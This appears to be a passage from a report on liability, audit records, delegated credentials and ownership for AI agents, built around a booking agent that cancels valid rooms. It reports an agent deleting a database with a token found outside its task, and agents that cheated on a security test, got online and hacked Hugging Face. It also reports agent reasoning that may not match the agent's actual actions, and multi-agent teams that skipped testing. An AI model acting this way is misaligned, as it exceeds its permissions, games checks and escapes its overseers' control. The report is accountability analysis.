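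The company might then try to recover some of the money from the employee or the developer. Many countries make it difficult for an employer to claim from an employee for an ordinary mistake, and the employee may not be able to pay much. The company's claim against the developer would depend on their contract, which may cap the developer's liability or require the company to review cancellations itself.

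Suppose instead that a California court accepted negligence claims against both companies. It might put 50% of the fault on the travel company for granting cancellation rights without a test, 20% on the employee for clicking to approve, and 30% on the developer for a prompt that hid the rule. The travel company would be liable for its own share and its employee's, a total of $3,080, and the developer for $1,320. For financial losses, California generally lets a claimant collect the full amount from either defendant and leaves the two to settle up afterwards.

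If the prompt had included a clear warning, the employee's share would be larger and the developer's smaller, but her employer would still pay hers. The customers would receive $4,400 either way. Legally, the click matters mainly to the two companies. The employee's greater risk may be losing her job.

The small sums also help explain why such cases seldom reach court. Few people would sue over a $400 hotel room when the lawyer and software expert needed to prove a design defect would cost more than that. Moffatt won a similar amount, but without a lawyer, in a tribunal designed for small claims, and against a company that had supplied the misleading answer itself. A developer whose agent causes many small losses at different companies may never have to pay for any of them, even if the law is clear.

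### Gaps for developers, and proposals to close them

Rossini (2026) says in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2 December) that essential gaps remain in legal liability for agents, especially for the developers of AI models. Existing law partly supports this view. Often two companies stand between a model developer and the person harmed, one that buys access to the model to build an agent and one that buys the agent to deploy it. The developer has no contract with the victim, seldom owes a duty to prevent strangers' financial losses, and can point to the other companies' choices. Yet it may be the only party able to correct a tendency that shows up in thousands of agents.

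But there is a reasonable case for limiting the model developer's liability. The developer can't see most of the systems its model will operate, and it did not give the booking agent the right to cancel rooms. If it had to pay whenever a deployer set up an agent badly, deployers would have less reason to be careful. A claim against the developer would be fairer if the harm came from the model's own behaviour, such as working around a restriction, and the developer had seen that behaviour in tests.

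Another approach would shift liability away from users as they give up control. Macfarlanes' *The rise of AI agents and the impact on human oversight* compares agents with self-driving cars in the United Kingdom, where the manufacturer takes on more responsibility once a car can effectively drive itself. The law firm suggests that responsibility for agents could move towards those who design or deploy their core functions. It is usually clear who was driving a car at a given moment, but an agent that asks for approval every few minutes leaves its user nominally in control throughout. Under such a rule, a developer could avoid liability by adding more approval prompts, even though these may make users less attentive.

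### The Harvard proposal: dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, base their "canine agentic framework" on medieval English law, which distinguished safe dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, foxes and wolves. They classify AI systems by how risky the systems are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

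| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives bad business advice. Its owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. The law mostly tolerates it. |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients. Its owner is liable and faces closer regulation. | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents outside anyone's control. |

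One advantage of the framework is that nobody has to decide whether an AI has intentions or deserves blame. Medieval villagers likewise made a dog's owner pay without first settling what the dog was thinking. The framework also draws attention to systems without an accountable owner, which ordinary liability law handles badly. Weinstock thinks agents may cause more and more harm that traditional methods can't anticipate or compensate.

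The animal comparison is less helpful for dividing responsibility among several owners. The booking agent looks like a Pomeranian, and its owner should pay for the rooms. But a model developer, an agent builder and the travel company each control part of it, and the categories alone don't determine which of them counts as the owner. An agent can also change category as soon as its permissions change. It is fairly harmless while it only flags duplicates, but becomes riskier once somebody lets it cancel bookings or issue refunds.

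Later English law made the keeper of a normally tame animal strictly liable for an injury if he already knew that the animal was dangerous in that way. A similar rule for agents would make a company liable, without further proof of carelessness, once it knew that its agent cancelled valid bookings. The rule might also discourage companies from testing their agents, because it would cover only the faults they knew about. A legislature could avoid this by extending the rule to faults a company should have known about.

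Wolves are the hardest category because a victim who can't identify an owner has nobody to sue. Medieval people killed wolves, which protected people but compensated no one. Farrar gives as one version of this scenario an event from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a security test, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This surprised the people who had made the agents, but the agents weren't wolves, because they still had an identifiable developer, just as a dog that slips its lead still has an owner. OpenAI's loss of control would instead be a reason to ask whether it had taken enough care.

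## How can an agent's action be traced to someone who answers for it?

A liability rule does little for a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm or show what it did. With good records and credentials, people can often trace an agent's action to a person, but it is harder to make sure that this person had any control over the action.

### What a record has to contain

Suppose a stranded customer, the travel company and the agent's developer disagree about the 11 lost rooms. A log containing only "40 cancellations" and the name of the employee who approved them would help little in settling the dispute. A useful record has to cover five things.

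| What to record | What it helps to settle | In the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | What the user asked for | Cancel duplicates, with no definition of a duplicate |
| The permissions in force | What the agent could do, and who allowed it | The right to cancel, and the name of whoever granted it |
| What the overseer saw | Whether she could have spotted the fault | 40 names, without the surname rule or the email addresses |
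| What she approved | How far her consent went | These 40 cancellations, once |
| What the agent executed | Whether it kept to what she approved | Each cancellation, with its booking number and time |

The company should save the agent's permissions with each action, because they change. Users widen them by clicking "always allow", as Wang and colleagues note, and companies tighten them after an accident. If the company keeps only the current permissions, it loses the evidence of what the agent was allowed to do when it acted.

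An approval can also cover actions taken much later. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project, according to IMDA. A command that runs in June may therefore have been approved in March, possibly by someone who has since left.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, the user reads that a backup command will not modify the original database. If that explanation were wrong, a log that recorded only the command would make the overseer look careless, even though she had relied on the explanation.

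IMDA suggests that organisations track how quickly overseers respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions, since very quick responses may be a sign of fatigue. If the travel employee approved 40 names in three seconds, she can't have checked them. But if another 60 prompts were waiting, her employer may have given her too little time. If the company logs her speed but not her workload, its records can be used to blame her but won't show whether the company was also at fault.

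The company that keeps the log is often a party to the dispute. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of an agent's failures. This stops people from removing an embarrassing entry, but it doesn't make the entry accurate or complete. The best evidence of what the agent did usually comes from the system that carried out the command, here the booking system, rather than from the agent.

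### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and users can ask them for an explanation afterwards. IMDA warns that the written reasoning "may not be a faithful explanation of the agent's actions". A model can produce a sensible justification that has little to do with why it acted.

An explanation given afterwards has the further weakness that an agent can retrieve notes from an earlier session without remembering the decision. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that chains of accountability presuppose someone who persists over time and bears responsibility for past choices. If a manager opens a new session and asks why the agent matched surnames, it will compose an answer from whatever records it can reach, and the answer may be just as fluent when those records don't contain the reason.

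Some companies nevertheless rely on agents' reasoning for their audits. At Dayos, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, an agent handles about 60% of support tickets without an engineer, all of them reversible jobs such as password resets. The agent produces a chain of reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer examines a selection every two weeks. This could reveal faulty logic, but the reviewer would learn more by also checking the results, such as whether each new password went to the right person.

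The agent's account of its action still belongs in the record. It can suggest an explanation, which investigators can test by running the task again with one detail changed. For example, they could give two customers named Tan different surnames and see whether the agent then keeps both bookings. The account also matters if the overseer read it before approving the action, because it was part of the information she had, whether or not it was true.

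### How a credential ties an agent to a person

If several agents share an employee's login, a log will show her name beside actions she knew nothing about. IMDA therefore recommends giving every agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) had earlier proposed that even a single running instance of an AI system could have an identifier, with information about the system attached.

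An identifier alone doesn't show who gave the agent its powers. For that, South and colleagues proposed "authenticated delegation" in 2025, building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that already let people log into one service with an account from another. At the travel company, it could work like this:

1. The company issues the agent an identity and a secret key, which the agent's software uses to sign its requests.
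2. A manager logs in and proves who she is.
3. She signs a delegation that names herself, the agent and its powers. For example, the agent may read all bookings and cancel up to five a day until Friday.
4. The agent presents the delegation to the booking system when it asks to cancel a room.
5. The booking system checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the request falls within the agent's powers. It should also check that the manager has those powers herself, since IMDA advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.
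6. If everything is in order, the system cancels the room and logs the agent, the manager and the delegation together.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a similar arrangement for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that defines which employees' records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and how much money it can transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits, blocks anything outside them and logs the attempt. IMDA's description of the system includes no figures on how often it has stopped a mistake.

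### What a valid credential cannot prove

A valid credential shows that an agent had access, but not that anyone wanted it to use that access for what it did. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database with a token it had found "in a file completely unrelated to the task", according to a post by the company's founder quoted in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). Railway's system accepted the token because it was valid. A token that worked only with one agent's secret key would have been useless to another agent that happened to find it.

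A credential doesn't show that an action was sensible, even if its rightful holder used it. If the manager had let the agent cancel up to 50 bookings, all 11 wrong cancellations would have been within its powers. The signature would show that she had granted those powers, but not that she understood how the agent would choose bookings to cancel. She might have accepted a default setting, or someone else might have been using her computer.

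IMDA also points out that today's identity management systems were built for single users with fixed permissions. They work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different rights, or when it creates other agents and passes work to them.

### The cost to privacy

A record that links every action to a person can also reveal how that person lives. If an agent makes clinic appointments, buys books and answers messages under one identifier, the businesses it deals with could combine their records of its activity. Records of oversight raise a similar problem at work. IMDA suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" overseers whose decisions differ from the norm, and an employer could use the same data to discipline people for working slowly.

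Customers lose some privacy too. The company has to keep a copy of 40 customers' names to preserve what the travel employee saw, and it may need to keep their email addresses to show what she could have found. A log that nobody can delete would keep this data indefinitely.

Actions can be traced in ways that expose less personal information. An agent could use a different pseudonym with each business, while its issuer keeps the link to a real person and reveals it only in a dispute. However, whoever holds that link could abuse it and becomes an attractive target for hackers. Terminal 3's payroll agent receives only reference codes, never salaries or bank details, because the sensitive calculations happen inside the secure hardware. A company could also keep only a digital fingerprint of each screen in its permanent log and delete the screen once the time for claims has passed. An investigator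 could use the fingerprint to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to recreate a deleted one.

### Naming an owner for each agent

An agent's credential identifies whoever delegated its powers, but that person may not be the best one to explain what happened. Organisations are therefore starting to name an owner for each agent. Singapore's framework is one of the most detailed official guides to doing this. It was announced on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Naming an owner therefore doesn't transfer the company's liability to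 that person.

Under the framework, organisations should tie each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last two options don't identify a responsible person on their own. Someone in the department must have the job of explaining the agent's actions, and a supervising agent needs an owner of its own. Elsewhere, IMDA recommends giving users a human contact who is responsible for the agent and can deal with malfunctions and complaints.

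IMDA also spreads responsibility over several groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. The accounting firm PwC Singapore does something similar with an application that drafts sections of internal reports:

- The **use case owner** is accountable for using the application responsibly and for making sure that people oversee it properly.
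- The **technology risk team** advises on risks and access rights.
- The **development team** builds the application and watches for changes in the underlying model.
- The **users** check each draft before anyone relies on it.

Under such a division, the travel employee would answer for how she checked the list, but someone else would have to explain why she had to check it that way. The framework's examples come from the companies themselves, though, and it doesn't compare how disputes turned out with and without a named owner.

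### What the expert panel agreed on

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who answered, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents this way might be fine when little was at stake.

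The vote measures the opinions of invited experts rather than company practice. The experts could have read the statement differently, because engineers and philosophers don't mean the same thing by "autonomous". The panel's organisers drew two recommendations that are in tension. One was to "Name a human accountable for every decision", and the other was to govern the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it.

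### A name without power

SmarterArticles objects that naming one person is much easier than building a system of shared responsibility, and that courts, regulators and newspapers will look for the name first. An owner with little control over the agent could then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for its failures. SmarterArticles also reports a study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026, which found that employers expected workers to defend decisions that AI had made. If workers no longer learned anything from the people who heard their explanations, having to justify the AI's output often pushed them to go along with it.

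The objection is sound, but leaving the agent without an owner would be worse for the stranded customers, who would have nobody to ask. A better answer is to give the owner powers that match what she has to answer for. She would need at least to be able to:

- see the full record, including the permissions and the results
- narrow the agent's permissions or stop it, without first asking someone whose targets depend on it
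- refuse or postpone an update, such as a new model, until someone has tested it
- decide how many prompts each overseer has to answer
- put an objection in writing to a named superior, who then answers for overruling her.

The last of these matters because no owner controls everything. A company can't let every agent's owner set her own budget, and she can't inspect another firm's model. But if she asked for a rule that matched email addresses and her director refused to pay for it, the record should include her request and the refusal, so that the director has to explain it. Companies have to close some gaps by contract. IMDA advises deployers to demand features such as separate identity tokens for each agent and logs of the tools it used, and to restrict the agent or choose another product if the supplier can't provide them.

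An organisation can test its choice of owner by imagining a plausible accident and asking what she could have done, within her own authority, to prevent it. If she could have done nothing, she can still be a contact for complaints, but the organisation should name someone else to answer for the decision.

### When several agents share the work

Suppose the travel company replaces its agent with three. One searches for duplicates, another decides which booking to drop, and a third cancels rooms. The third agent receives a list and works through it correctly. To find out why a room was lost, an investigator has to follow the work back through each handover, so every record needs to identify the request that led to it. In a longer chain with ten handovers, if each has a 98% chance of leaving a full record, independently of the others, the trail is complete only about 82% of the time.

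Even a complete trail may not reveal an obvious culprit, because each agent may have done its own job and none may have been assigned to check the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this problem with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, they asked for software that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which at $4,000 each would exceed the budget.

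Either a single agent or a team of nine agents (one project manager and eight coders) wrote the software. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

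Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team kept to their own part of the software, and teams tested the finished product less often than single agents did. When teams found that the software was missing patients, they were also less likely to fix it. After the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

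This is good evidence that the behaviours are associated with the gap, but it doesn't prove that they cause it. An AI model identified the behaviours by reading transcripts, already knowing how each run had ended. It did have to support its findings with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same explanation worked consistently for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, so a model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other.

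### Appointing a safety lead

The researchers then tried to close the gap. On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close it, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished product and could change any file. With both changes, teams did about as well as single agents. The same was true on the news task, except with one model, which remained 8 points behind.

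Results were similar when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious clients, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams that had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command wrote proposals that scored better on ethics than a single agent's.

Two arrangements that failed on the sepsis task bear on whether to name a human owner, though they don't settle it. In one, every coder was personally responsible for safety and had permission to fix anything, but the duty did not fall to anyone in particular. In the other, coders had to report concerns to the project manager, which had the duty but could not edit files. The safety lead had both the duty and the authority to change files. The researchers did not test a lead without that authority, so the effect of the title alone is unknown.

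The parallel with people is also limited, because an AI safety lead doesn't get tired, fear for its job or hesitate to criticise a colleague, and all the agents were versions of Claude. The experiment measured whether the software was safer, not whether anyone could explain a missed case to a patient's family. It gives companies a reason to put one party in charge of the whole result, with real authority, but it is not evidence that blaming a named employee is fair or prevents harm.

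An AI agent serving as safety lead can't answer to anyone outside the team either. If the travel company appointed one and it overlooked the surname rule, the customers would still need a person to explain why the company had relied on it. That person should be whoever had the power to take the agent out of service.
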